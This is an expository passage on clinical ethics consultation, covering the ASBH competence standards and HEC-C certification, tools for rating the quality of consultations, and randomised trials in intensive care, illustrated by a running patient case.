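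More recent research has examined harder questions, with more modest results. Molewijk, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Two years of ethics reflection groups about coercion in psychiatry*, surveyed employees in seven Norwegian departments that held regular sessions on restraint, forced treatment and similar measures. The 1,068 questionnaires from 817 employees were more mixed than the earlier focus groups in *The significance of ethics reflection groups in mental health care* (Hem, Molewijk and colleagues, 2018), where the 127 participants gave mostly praise. Over time, those who attended the sessions came to see coercion as somewhat more offensive to patients. Those who had presented a case gave lower scores for teamwork, the handling of disagreement, and the involvement of patients and families.

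Presenting a case may make people notice faults in their team, or people who already see faults may bring more cases. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because more than three quarters of the employees answered only once. The differences were small, and several disappeared once the researchers adjusted for department and profession. All seven departments held sessions, so there was no comparison group, and the survey measured attitudes to coercion, not how often staff used it.

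*Effectiveness of CURA* uses the shortened Euro-MCD to evaluate a different tool for ethical reflection. Scores rose for individual competence, teamwork and moral action, with the largest rise on the item about speaking up. Four items did not rise significantly, including the two about patients and families, which cover responding to their values and needs and being able to justify care to them.

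The newest questionnaire is designed to make flattering answers less tempting. In *Assessing ethical competence and ethical climate*, Bartholdson, Bennesved and colleagues (2026) ask staff how difficult they find tasks such as understanding a patient whose values they do not share, so that admitting a weakness feels normal. They tested the wording and scales on 176 of the 1,159 Swedish ambulance clinicians they had invited. The questionnaire measured consistently, but nobody has yet shown that it can detect a change after a series of sessions. They also note that findings conflict on whether ethics support reduces moral distress, the strain of being unable to do what one thinks right, and that some distress may be a sign of moral sensitivity worth keeping.

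Many of these researchers helped develop the method they evaluate. Molewijk and Widdershoven, for example, helped create both the dilemma method and the Euro-MCD. They have published disappointing results as well as good ones, but independent studies would be stronger evidence.

### How other countries organise support

Norway combines reflection groups with committees. The state requires its hospital trusts, the public bodies that run the hospitals, to have clinical ethics committees, which advise on cases but do not decide them. The Centre for Medical Ethics at the University of Oslo trains staff and has its own step-by-step method for reflection groups. For the psychiatric study, it gave 23 employees five days of training, and they then led sessions in their own departments. This is an inexpensive way to spread the practice, but Haan and colleagues found in their review that participants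 trust a facilitator more if she is from outside the team.

Swedish hospitals mostly use group reflection too, but Bartholdson and colleagues point out that Sweden has no national strategy for ethics support, so goals, methods and access vary from place to place.

No law requires hospitals in the United Kingdom to have an ethics committee. Existing committees grew out of local initiative, and their advice has no legal force. The courts settle disputes that nobody else can resolve, as they did for Charlie Gard. A hospital can therefore let its committee lapse more easily than a Norwegian trust could. Ethics support in Britain also takes place outside committees. One study in Haan and colleagues' review followed military medical staff who used the four-box method in case conferences on deployment, and the staff found it effective for reaching consensus.

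Some German hospitals combine the two traditions. Aachen, for example, holds facilitated meetings and gives recommendations on request. Germany has also gone further than most of Europe in setting standards for the people who do this work. Its Academy for Ethics in Medicine, a professional society, offers three levels of certification, for advising on cases, coordinating a service and training others.

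## Who may give ethics advice: competence standards and certification

The German academy certifies people for particular jobs, such as advising on cases or coordinating a service. In the United States, a consultant can practise without a certificate. The main safeguard there is a list of the knowledge and skills a consultant should have, which ASBH first published in 1998 and revised in 2011 and 2025. Each hospital decides how closely to follow it.

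### What a consultant should know and be able to do

ASBH's draft third edition divides competence into knowledge, skills and personal attributes. The knowledge covers nine areas, and a consultant could have used all of them in Mr Adler's case.

| Area of knowledge | What it might answer in Mr Adler's case |
|---|---|
| Moral reasoning and ethical theory, including religious and case-based approaches | How to weigh a chance of going home against the risk of a life he refused |
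| Common ethical issues and concepts | What a surrogate should base her decision on |
| Health systems | Who would pay for months on a ventilator |
| Clinical context | What two more weeks in intensive care would involve |
| The hospital itself | Where in the record an advance directive should be |
| The hospital's policies | What staff must do before they withdraw life support |
| Beliefs of local patients and staff | Whether his faith or community shaped his wishes |
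| Professional codes and guidelines | What medical societies advise about trials of treatment |
| Health law | Whether the form naming Ruth outranks Daniel's place as next of kin |

An ethics consultant needs some medical and legal knowledge but need not be a doctor or a lawyer. She should know that kidney disease can lead to dialysis, for example, but she does not diagnose anyone. She may also explain what a law implies for an ethical decision without giving legal advice. Most people lack some of the necessary knowledge when they start. Clinicians often need training in moral reasoning, while philosophers may need to learn how a hospital works.

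The skills fall into three groups. Analytic skills include separating the ethical question from the medical and legal ones, justifying a range of acceptable options, and noticing how one's own values affect the analysis. Process skills include deciding who should take part, running a meeting, and writing the note. Interpersonal skills include listening, drawing out people's moral views, and representing those views fairly to others, as when the consultant tells Daniel what Ruth remembers. ASBH considers skills harder to acquire than knowledge because they take practice. It also warns consultants against relying on the habits of their first profession, as when a doctor starts diagnosing during an ethics meeting.

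The attributes are personal qualities, including compassion, patience, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, curiosity about what is at stake for others, courage in dealing with unequal power, and integrity even when it is risky. ASBH's first edition called these "character", and the second called them "attributes, attitudes, and behaviors". The third edition settled on "attributes" because the word seemed value-neutral, even though the list includes virtues such as courage and compassion.

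### Two levels, shared by a team

Basic knowledge is a general understanding of an area, and advanced knowledge is a thorough and detailed one. Someone with basic knowledge of medical decision-making understands what informed consent requires and what decision-making capacity consists of. Someone with advanced knowledge also understands how to support a patient whose capacity is impaired and when persuasion becomes coercion. Skills have the same two levels. A consultant with basic skills can list the acceptable options, while one with advanced skills can weigh them and justify each ethically.

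Every member of a small team must have all of the attributes and at least basic competence in every item of knowledge and skill. For each item, at least one member must be advanced. An intensive care nurse, a chaplain and a philosopher might between them cover clinical matters, listening and moral reasoning at an advanced level. But if none of them knows the state's law on surrogates in detail, the team is not competent to handle Mr Adler's case. It needs advanced knowledge only of the health law that bears on the case.

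The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) requires every member of a consultation team to have basic competence so that each can take a full part in the discussion. This also makes it safer to divide expertise among the members. A philosopher who knows a little about surrogate decision-makers, for example, will realise that a signed form may change the case and can ask someone who knows more. People who lack the basics may attend only as learners. ASBH also advises against assembling a team from whoever is free that day, because the team may lack expertise the case requires.

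A consultant who works alone must be advanced in every area. Some educators set the requirements on a five-stage scale from medical training, which runs from novice to expert. They expect every consultant to reach the second stage, "advanced beginner", and a solo consultant to reach the fourth, "proficient". The standard for solo work matters because nearly a fifth of services in Fox's second survey generally used a single consultant. ASBH concedes that many hospitals lack the expertise to assess advanced knowledge and suggests that they judge the quality of the consultations instead, though that may not be much easier for them.

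### What changed between the editions

The rule about basic and advanced competence has stayed the same since 1998. The 2011 edition allowed a single consultant, a small team or the full ethics committee to carry out a consultation. The third edition drops the full committee, though a consultant may still ask for its opinion on a novel problem. ASBH's reason is that some hospitals had used large numbers of people to make up for a lack of competence. A full committee is also slow to convene and too big for an intimate conversation. In Fox's second survey, about one service in six generally used the full committee, and those services would now fall below the minimum standard.

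The third edition of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation* also adds organisational ethics, meaning work that is not about one current patient, such as writing policy, answering general questions, teaching, and sitting on hospital committees. All consultants need at least basic skill in it. Because this work is not strictly consultation, the drafters proposed changing the title to refer to "consultants", but the published edition kept the old title.

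### How many consultants have formal training

By Fox's second survey, 8 percent of consultants had a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, up from 5 percent in 2000. Another 40 percent had learned consultation under the formal, direct supervision of an experienced colleague, and 41 percent, or about 11,000 people, had learned independently.

Some consultants without formal training are probably very good. A palliative care nurse who has spent 20 years talking to dying patients and their families may have better interpersonal skills than a new bioethics graduate. But if she has worked without supervision, an experienced consultant may never have pointed out what she missed. Trained consultants are more common in large, urban and teaching hospitals. Because large hospitals each handle far more cases, a patient's chance of meeting a trained consultant is probably better than 8 percent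 overall, and worse in a small rural hospital.

### The HEC-C credential

ASBH set up a certification commission in 2017 and began certifying consultants the following year. Those who pass may call themselves Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified, or HEC-C. In 2022 the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, which accredits certification programmes in health care, accredited this one. ASBH's *HEC-C Program Application* (2021) sets out what a candidate needs:

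- at least a bachelor's degree
- at least 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years
- a supervisor or peer, for each job listed, who can "generally attest" to that experience
- a pledge to follow ASBH's code of ethics
- a pass in a multiple-choice exam, taken on a computer

The exam has 110 questions, according to Baylor College of Medicine. It covers assessing a case, analysing it, managing the process, and evaluating and improving the service. ASBH based the exam outline on its 2017 study of the consultant's role, and the exam draws on the 22 reference works that Brummett and Watson criticised. These include ASBH's own training guide, a book of cases and the second edition of its competence standards. Consultants must renew their certification through a separate application, according to ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*.

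The 400 hours work out at about two a week. Candidates report their own monthly average and do not have to show experience in all four parts, so someone could qualify without ever leading a family meeting. Curbside advice counts towards the total on the 2021 form, even though under ASBH's draft standards consultants should generally decline to give it.

*Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* gave an early count of 225 applications and 209 people certified, less than 1 percent of those doing consultations. The number has grown since, but even ten times as many would be under 8 percent. Most patients who meet an ethics consultant therefore probably meet one who isn't certified.

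The HEC-C certifies only the basic level, which is enough for a member of a team but not for a consultant working alone. Patients and hospital managers could easily miss this, because in many professions "certified" means qualified to practise independently. ASBH would like every hospital to employ at least one certified person who also has the knowledge and skill to consult independently.

### What a written exam can test

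An exam can test whether a candidate knows that a surrogate appointed by the patient takes priority over the next of kin, and whether she can pick the best next step in a family dispute from four options. It cannot show whether she would have phoned Ruth after the doctor described Ruth as "not ready to let go", or whether Ruth would have trusted her enough to talk about her father's earlier illness. It also cannot measure attributes such as the courage to contradict a senior doctor.

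ASBH acknowledges in the draft standards that the exam does not directly assess skills, but tests the knowledge on which they rest. It is less careful on its public page about the programme, where it claims that certification evaluates "your knowledge and skills".

Quality attestation, an earlier scheme that Eric Kodish and colleagues described in 2013, came closer to testing skill. Assessors would examine a portfolio of the consultant's work and then interview her. A portfolio can show how the consultant reasoned about a real patient, and an interviewer can ask why she never spoke to the patient's sister. But the candidate prepares the portfolio herself, two assessors may disagree about it, and the process takes many hours of experts' time for each person. An exam holds every candidate to the same standard and costs much less to run for thousands of people. Neither method involves watching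 the consultant with a family. Hospitals can assess skills more directly with instruments such as the Neiswanger Institute for Bioethics' Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills tool, which ASBH suggests for consultants who are not certified.

There is still no agreement on how to assess competence, according to Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program*, though a defender of the programme replies there that its eligibility rules and exam are "based on data and evidence". A study of the consultant's role is good evidence that the exam covers the work consultants do, but not that those who pass give better advice than those who fail. ASBH accepts that the field has no established measure of good outcomes that could test this. *What the HEC-C?* (2020), by a team of professional ethicists who took part in the first round of certification to support the effort, describes weaknesses as well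 as benefits.

A sensible compromise would be to use the exam as a first filter and have an experienced consultant observe new consultants at work. That would be hard to arrange in hospitals that have no experienced consultants.

### The duties in the code of ethics

ASBH's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (2014) lists seven duties: be competent, act with integrity, manage conflicts of interest, protect private information, contribute to the field, communicate responsibly in public, and promote just health care. Competence includes continuing to train and letting peers review one's work. Consultants can contribute to the field through research, teaching, or mentoring.

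A consultant may have to break confidentiality to protect someone's life or prevent serious harm, and should then share as little as possible, only with those who need to know. Where appropriate, she should explain this beforehand. When she speaks in public, she should make clear whether she is speaking as a consultant, admit where there is no consensus, and decline to comment on subjects she does not know well enough. The duty of justice requires her to bring in people whose views others tend to overlook, and to make sure her recommendations do not reinforce an injustice.

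Under the duty of integrity, a consultant must not give a "stamp of approval" to practices that she believes violate agreed ethical standards, even if the hospital wants her to. She should also find a replacement and withdraw from a case if her own convictions conflict with the work. For example, ASBH says that a consultant with a strong moral objection to artificial reproduction should not take a post where such cases are routine.

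A consultant who is also a nurse or social worker should follow this code while consulting. Certified consultants have pledged to follow it, and they can lose the credential for making a false statement on the application. Uncertified consultants have made no such pledge, although their hospitals may hold them to the same rules.

### Does the credential reward conformity?

Engelhardt holds that the "ethics" in ethics consultation amounts to established law and enforceable policy. If he is right, a certification exam can show that a consultant knows the prevailing rules, but calling this competence in ethics suggests a moral authority that she does not have. The lawyer Giles Scofield, another longstanding critic, doubts that consultants have any expertise of their own to certify.

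Parts of ASBH's own guidance support the worry about conformity. Its draft standards state that articles contradicting the guidance of professional organisations should generally carry "significantly less weight" than that guidance. The rule on personal convictions may also keep people who reject a settled norm out of the jobs where it comes up most often. And a multiple-choice question needs one correct answer, so the exam suits norms that the profession regards as settled. If the exam had existed in 1975, a candidate who agreed with the Quinlans might have had to mark her own view as wrong.

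A consultant can know a norm without accepting it, just as a law student can pass an exam on a statute she would like to see repealed. Knowing the prevailing view well makes it easier to criticise. ASBH also requires knowledge of several rival moral theories and of religious teaching. A shared standard helps families too, because without one the limits on their choices would vary more between consultants.

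This seems a good defence of the credential if the credential is taken to show only that its holder knows the norms and can apply them. ASBH comes close to this limited claim when it describes the HEC-C as endorsing "knowledge of key concepts in healthcare ethics". The credential does not resolve Engelhardt's doubt about where the norms get their authority, but an exam could not be expected to.

### The burden on small hospitals

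The other main objection is practical. At the median of three cases a year, a consultant who spent 20 hours on each would have 240 of the 400 hours she needs after four years. In a hospital with fewer than 100 beds, at one case a year, she would have 80. Teaching or policy work might fill some of the gap, but she probably has another full-time job. Formal training also costs money that a small rural hospital may not have, and some of these hospitals struggle to maintain even a committee. ASBH cites a survey of 230 small or rural hospitals in which only 60 percent had a formal ethics committee.

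ASBH does not require a hospital to employ certified staff. A hospital may use the HEC-C to check competence, design its own test, or do both. Consultants can learn the basics from week-long courses, conferences and reading. Where there is not enough expertise, ASBH suggests that several hospitals share one service, that a nursing home refer its cases to a nearby hospital, or that an outside consultant work with local committee members while training them. The outside consultant can take part by video if she is too far away, although ASBH considers it harder to build trust that way. An administrator who lacks the competence to advise may pass on calls but should not give advice.

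The low number of cases is a better argument for sharing consultants than for lowering the standard. ASBH notes that skills weaken without regular practice, so a well-trained consultant would struggle to maintain hers with one case a year. If she covered ten such hospitals, she would see ten cases a year. But she would not know each hospital's staff and community as well as a local nurse does, and that knowledge is also part of the standards. Pairing the outside consultant with local staff is the most promising of these arrangements, provided that the hospital pays for their time.

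## How the quality of ethics advice is checked

A hospital that pays for an outside ethics consultant will want to know whether her advice is good. The patient's outcome rarely shows this, though it often does for a cardiologist's advice. If Mr Adler dies at the end of the two-week trial, the trial may still have been the right advice, because he wanted the chance. If he recovers, a consultant who proposed the trial without phoning Ruth would have been right by luck.

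Assessors judge ethics consultations by things such as the consultant's note, her conduct in the meeting, or the opinions of colleagues and families. Yoon, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations*, reviewed 104 articles on the subject and called the existing methods "piecemeal". Some services assessed the consultant, some the process and some the decision, and the assessors ranged from the consultants themselves to hospital administrators. One measure was the number of referrals, on the theory that people keep calling a service they trust.

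### Scoring the written record

The best-known method for scoring written consultation records is the Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool (ECQAT), developed at the VA. The VA had more than 18,000 consultations to draw on, which its consultants had entered in the same software since 2008, according to Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation*.

A rater reads the record of one consultation and looks at four elements, which Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, identified while developing and testing the method:

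- the ethics question
- the information specific to the consultation, such as the medical facts and the patient's preferences
- the ethical analysis
- the conclusions or recommendations

She then gives the whole record one score from 1 ("poor") to 4 ("strong"), and only a 3 or 4 is acceptable. The scoring is holistic, meaning that the rater judges the record as a whole instead of adding up marks for its parts. This makes sense because one flaw can spoil the rest. Suppose the consultant had kept her first version of the question about Mr Adler, which relied on his son's report, and analysed it well. Under a points system she might have lost only a quarter of the marks, although her advice would have been useless. The drawback is that two raters may weigh the same flaw differently.

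In *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, an editorial published with the tool in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, the Stanford bioethicist David Magnus reports 43 percent agreement between raters on the four-point scale and 74 percent on the choice between pass and fail. He calls the first figure poor and the second reasonable.

"Reasonable" may be generous. If the figures are the percentage of scores on which raters agreed, some of that agreement is due to chance. Two raters who passed or failed records at random, with equal probability, would agree half the time, so 74 percent is about half of the way from chance to perfect agreement: (74 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.48. Raters choosing at random among four levels would agree a quarter of the time, so 43 percent is only about a quarter of the way: (43 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.24. Real raters probably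 favour some scores over others, which makes chance agreement more likely and these results somewhat worse.

In *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation*, Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues (2018) trained 28 ethics consultants in six online sessions. In each session, the consultants rated one or two records, compared their scores with those experts had already agreed on, and discussed them. The consultants became more accurate with practice, but only a minority reached the target of matching the experts at least 80 percent of the time.

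The consultants were better at recognising strong and poor records than at scoring the ones in between. This matters because the pass mark falls between 2 and 3. A service could use the ECQAT with some confidence to find its worst records, but should be cautious about failing anyone over a borderline one. The experts' scores are also judgements, so matching them shows only that a rater has learned to judge as the experts do.

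Nadolny, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *Quality Assessment of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, tried the ECQAT on 21 records in Halle, Germany. Scoring a record took 11 minutes on average, which is short enough for routine use. They had most trouble deciding how much detail to expect and, in some records, telling where the analysis ended and the recommendations began. They also point out that the score depends heavily on the record's format, since some institutions write a short summary and others a full account. A consultant who used the four boxes, which have no place for the ethics question, might score badly after an excellent consultation.

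Toby Schonfeld, who directs the VA's ethics center, argues roughly that ethics consultants should write better notes (Kusterbeck, 2025, *Ethicists Make Changes to Improve Consult Documentation*). Poor notes make recommendations hard for clinicians to follow and leave an ethics service with little to learn from.

A good note can still rest on a false account of the case. Suppose the consultant had never phoned Ruth, the daughter. The consultant could have written a clear question, reported what Daniel said, stated the law on next of kin correctly and concluded that it was permissible to stop the ventilator. A rater might have noticed that Ruth was missing from the list of informants. But if the consultant had added that Ruth disagreed because she was "not ready to let go", the rater would have had little reason to doubt that account. Raters would have the same difficulty with any written advice,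 including a chatbot's.

### Scoring what the consultant does

The Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills tool, or ACES, is for assessing the meeting itself. Ethicists at Loyola University Chicago created it in 2014. Trained raters watch a consultant run a simulated case, live or on video, and look for particular behaviours under 11 headings. They mark each behaviour as done, not done or done incorrectly. These examples come from Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric*:

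| The consultant should | Done | Done incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Identify herself | Gives her name and says she is the ethics consultant | Gives her name but not her role |
| Explain the purpose | Tells everyone why they are there | Suggests that it is just a family meeting, or that its purpose is to steer care in a certain way |
| Clarify | Asks follow-up questions about the parties' views | Follows up on only some of the relevant information |
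| Correct false expectations of her role | Explains that she informs and facilitates, and is nobody's advocate | Corrects them only in part |

The rubric's example of a false expectation is the remark, "You'll back me up on this, right?" If Mr Adler's doctor said that as the meeting began and the consultant just smiled, the doctor would think she had an ally, and Ruth and Daniel might think so too. The consultant would be unlikely to record this in her note, but a rater watching the meeting would mark the item "not done". Nadolny and colleagues suggest that such communication may be the core of an ethics consultation, and the ECQAT does not cover it.

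The raters need to be competent too. They learn to use the tool on a training website, where they score a consultant on video. To set a pass mark for raters, Wasson, Adams and colleagues, in *Setting a Standard for Use of the Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES)*, used a modified Angoff procedure, a method from exam design. In the basic form of the method, experts imagine a rater who is only just competent and estimate her chance of getting each item right. The sum of the estimates is the pass mark. If the experts think that nine in ten such raters would notice that a consultant never introduced herself, and six in ten would notice that she left a false expectation uncorrected, those two items add 1.5 to the pass mark. The result depends on the experts' idea of "just competent", but they have to state that idea item by item. A pass mark for raters does not settle how many of the behaviours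 a competent consultant must show.

Simulation has drawbacks. The consultant knows she is being watched, the grieving daughter is an actor, and the case contains hidden facts, such as a form in the family doctor's files, only if the scriptwriter thought of them. A checklist also measures whether a consultant does something more than how well she does it, so she could score well by asking all the right follow-up questions in a tone that made the family stop talking.

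The item on her role also favors one side of the dispute about facilitation, because raters give credit to a consultant who explains that she is not directive. A consultant who followed Frush and Curlin and gave the family her honest recommendation might lose marks, but the lower score would reflect a disagreement about what a good consultation is.

### How far consultants agree

If ethics advice had no right answers, we would expect consultants to give very different advice on the same case. Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking tested this in a survey, published in 1993, of people attending the annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation. The sample was 154 people, and the response rate was 77 percent. Of those who responded, 81 percent sat on an ethics committee and 62 percent were ethics consultants.

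The questionnaire described seven imaginary patients in a persistent vegetative state. The cases differed in whether the patient had left an advance directive and in what the family wanted, and respondents wrote what they would recommend about life-prolonging treatment. In the case where the directive and the family both asked doctors to stop treatment, 93 percent recommended stopping all of it. Recommendations for the other six cases varied considerably.

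Fox and Stocking also looked at what influenced the answers. The patient's wishes mattered, but no respondent followed the advance directive in every case. Family wishes, the law, the use of scarce resources and the respondent's own preference about such treatment also played a part. Fox and Stocking tried to check the recommendations against published guidelines but found most of the guidelines too equivocal to use.

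This early study came five years before ASBH published any competence standards, and Fox, Daskal and Stocking (2007) followed it up in *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*. Paper cases also leave out most of what a consultant does. She cannot phone a patient's daughter or discover that the family and the doctors have misunderstood each other, and she has to give one recommendation on the form, where in practice she might have offered a range of options.

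More recently, ethicists have compared services using their real cases. Relias Media's *Ethics Services Want to Know How Consult Data Compare to Other Hospitals* describes an analysis of 703 consultations over two years at two academic medical centres that coded their cases using the same definitions. The researchers concluded that such comparisons could help hospitals improve. But the two centres treat different patients, so a difference between them would not show that their consultants would advise the same patient differently. Only a study that gives everyone the same case, as Fox and Stocking's did, can show that.

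### Error or a wide acceptable range

Consultants can recommend different options without any of them being mistaken, as long as each option is within the acceptable range. The six disputed cases may have been hard cases of this kind, with more than one good answer.

Researchers could ask each consultant which option she would recommend and which she would rule out, since recommendations alone don't show whether consultants disagree about what is permissible. Suppose that half would stop a patient's ventilator and half would continue. If nearly all of them accept the other half's choice as permissible, the range of acceptable options is wide and there is little to worry about. If each half thinks the other's choice is wrong, they disagree about the limits, and what a family may choose depends on who is on call.

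The reasons behind an answer also help in judging its quality. A consultant's wishes for her own care are irrelevant to what another person should have, so their influence in the survey looks like error whichever option was best. A more innocent explanation is that someone who thinks unconscious life worth preserving will want treatment for herself and recommend it to others for the same considered reason. Even so, ASBH warns against this influence in its draft, telling consultants to know their own values and avoid imposing them.

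Whether departing from advance directives was an error is harder to judge. A consultant who set aside a directive asking for indefinite life support could be acting within ASBH's norms, under which patients cannot demand treatment that clinicians consider inappropriate, but a consultant who set aside a clear refusal would need a very good reason.

Consultants could also read each other's reasons and then answer again. The second answer should be private because junior colleagues may otherwise defer to senior ones. A consultant who changes her mind because she had overlooked a sentence in the patient's advance directive has found her own error without an answer key. If people still differ once they all have the same facts and arguments, a wide range of acceptable answers becomes a more likely explanation than error.

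Agreement needs the same scrutiny. The 93 percent may have agreed because the answer was right or because they had all learned the same mistaken rule.

### Review by colleagues

Most of these methods need money or researchers. A hospital can more easily have its own consultants review past cases every month, quarter or year. Such a review may check only that each note contains an analysis and a recommendation, though a few American services have begun to judge how thorough the analysis is. Reviews are most useful for noticing patterns. One missed surrogate form looks like an accident, but four in a year would suggest that admissions staff don't ask about surrogates.

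Knowing how a case turned out biases reviewers. A decision to stop treatment looks wiser if the post-mortem showed hopeless damage. A service can reduce this bias by giving reviewers the record without the outcome and asking what they would have advised. It is harder to correct for the training, hospital policy and probably blind spots that close colleagues share. They may also dislike criticising each other. In a testimonial that Loyola publishes about ACES, an ethics director at a Catholic hospital system is pleased that his committee could practise on videos "without feeling like they were judging their peers".

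Outside reviewers avoid some of these problems. In ASBH's attestation pilot, assessors scored consultants' portfolios, each with six full case discussions and six one-page case descriptions, according to Health Care Ethics USA. Fins, Kodish and colleagues, in *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, found the method feasible, and the 23 portfolios received a fairly wide range of scores. Scores must vary to separate good consultants from weak ones, but careless scoring would also make them vary.

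Magnus points out that the assessors' training was inconsistent. He also thinks it was probably a mistake to tell candidates whether they had passed the portfolio stage before the oral exam. Checking whether low scorers also did badly in the oral was the way to test whether the portfolio scores meant anything, but people who have just failed are unlikely to turn up.

### Asking the people involved

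Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure. Services ask whether the consultation was helpful and timely, and whether the person would recommend it to others. *Do we understand the intervention?* lists other things evaluators ask about: clarity, support, stress and fairness. The surveys can be very small. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, a systematic review of 29 articles, includes one survey of 45 people who had requested ethics advice and another of 21 current and former members of the committees being evaluated, who were unlikely to be neutral.

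Even a large survey would mostly show whether people liked the advice they got. If the consultant had told Mr Adler's doctor in the corridor that she could stop the ventilator, the doctor would have had a quick, clear and helpful answer, and Daniel would have been grateful. Both would have recommended the service, and nobody would have sent Ruth a survey. Patients usually can't answer one themselves, and families may not want to in the weeks after a death.

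An ethics consultant sometimes has to disappoint people. When relatives and doctors agree on a plan that the patient's living will rules out, for instance, she has to object, and low satisfaction scores afterward might mean that she did her job. If her hospital judged her by those scores and by the number of requests she received, she would have a reason to please the people who request her help most often, usually doctors.

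Satisfaction does matter for facilitation, which is supposed to leave people feeling heard, and they are the best judges of that. But a service would learn more from specific questions, such as whether the consultant described their view accurately to the others, or whether someone important to the patient was missing from the discussion. Ruth could have answered both if the service had asked everyone with a stake in the case, not only the doctor who called.

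## What consultation changes for patients: trials and other studies

Relatives and doctors may praise a consultation that did not help the patient, so researchers have also looked for changes in treatment. Before 2000 the main evidence was a study by Dowdy and colleagues in an intensive care unit in Richmond. They compared patients whose cases an ethicist took up early with patients from a previous period. Rubenfeld (1998), in *Ethics Consults*, summarised the result as better communication, more do-not-resuscitate orders and shorter stays. But other changes in the unit between the two periods could also have caused these differences.

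A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide which patients get the new service. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, searched up to September 2018 for controlled studies of ethics support for adults. Its review, *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, includes four trials with 1,165 patients, all in intensive care.

### Four randomised trials

Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, led the first trial, published in 2000. Nurses in one hospital identified 70 patients whose care raised a conflict over values, and the researchers assigned half of them to receive a consultation from a member of the ethics committee. In each group, 21 of the 35 patients died. Those who died in the consultation group had spent an average of nine fewer days in intensive care and nearly eight fewer on a ventilator than those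 who died in the other group. With only 42 deaths, the true difference in intensive care days could be anywhere from about one to 17.

Schneiderman's second trial, published in 2003, covered seven hospitals and 551 patients. As in the first trial, staff had noticed a conflict, for example over whether to continue life support or turn to comfort care. A consultant responded within 24 hours, recommended next steps, wrote a note and followed the case. In the consultation group 63 percent of patients died, against 58 percent under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who died in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days in hospital, 1.4 fewer in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator than those who died under usual care. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004), a journal summary of the trial, adds that outcomes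 for survivors did not change.

These effects are much smaller than those in the first trial, and less certain than they look. Schneiderman's team reported a statistically significant reduction in intensive care days (p = 0.03), but the Cochrane reviewers calculated a range from 3.4 days fewer to half a day more. The two calculations may differ because a few very long stays distort the averages.

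Gilmer and colleagues later calculated the costs for about 300 of the patients who died. Treatment averaged $24,940 with consultation and $30,180 without. The average cost per day was about the same in both groups of the trial, so the saving seems to have come from fewer days of treatment.

The third trial took place in three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, randomised 62 patients for whom a doctor or nurse had requested a consultation. Twenty-six of the 33 patients in the consultation group died in hospital, compared with 21 of the 29 under usual care. The median hospital stay was 25 days with consultation and 70 without.

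Much of that difference probably arose before any consultation could have had an effect. Chen and colleagues also measured the stay from the moment the conflict appeared, and the medians were 7 days with consultation and 21 with usual care. Medians do not subtract exactly, but a gap of 45 days over the whole stay and only 14 after the conflict suggests that the usual-care patients had already been in hospital much longer when they entered the trial. Patients who have been in hospital that long may differ in other ways too. The 14-day gap is therefore the fairer figure, though it comes from a small trial at one hospital.

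Chen and colleagues also found that the parties reached a consensus on the goal of care for 28 of 33 patients with consultation and 7 of 29 without. But they defined consensus differently for the two groups. Under usual care, the family and the team had to agree on a plan, while in the consultation group it was enough that someone had followed one of the options the consultant suggested. Staff reported whether there was a consensus, so a family that had merely given in could be counted as agreeing.

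If consultation helps once a conflict has broken out, earlier consultation might help more. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested this at a San Francisco hospital with 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care. An ethicist automatically visited those in the consultation group, looked for open or hidden conflicts and followed a nine-step process. Among patients who died, length of stay, days on a ventilator, days of artificial feeding and costs were about the same in both groups. Scepticism among the researchers is unlikely to explain the result, because Schneiderman was a co-author and Veeva's *Proactive Ethics Intervention to Improve Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Care* records that the investigators had registered the hypothesis that stays would be shorter.

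| | Schneiderman, 2000 | Schneiderman, 2003 | Chen and colleagues | Andereck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 70 | 551 | 62 | 384 |
| Reason for the consultation | Conflict that nurses noticed | Conflict that staff noticed | Request from a doctor or nurse | Five days in intensive care |
| Died, consultation / usual care | 60% / 60% | 63% / 58% | 79% / 72% | 32% / 25% |
| Difference in intensive care days | 9 fewer | 1.4 fewer | 13 fewer | None |
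| Patients included in that difference | Those who died | Those who died | All | Those who died |

The most obvious explanation for the San Francisco result is that the trial used five days in intensive care as the trigger for consultation. Many patients who stay that long have no ethical conflict for an ethicist to help resolve. The Cochrane reviewers suggest this explanation too. But only 108 of the patients died, so the trial was probably too small to rule out a benefit of a day or two.

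### What offering a consultation tests

These trials randomly selected which patients the ethics service would approach, but that did not always determine who had a consultation. In Taiwan, two of the 33 patients in the consultation group did not have one because the researchers respected the attending physician's preference, and four of the 29 in the other group did. Chen and colleagues analysed all patients in their assigned groups, a method called intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps the groups comparable. If they had regrouped patients by what they received, the consultation group might have ended up with more patients whose doctors were already willing to talk.

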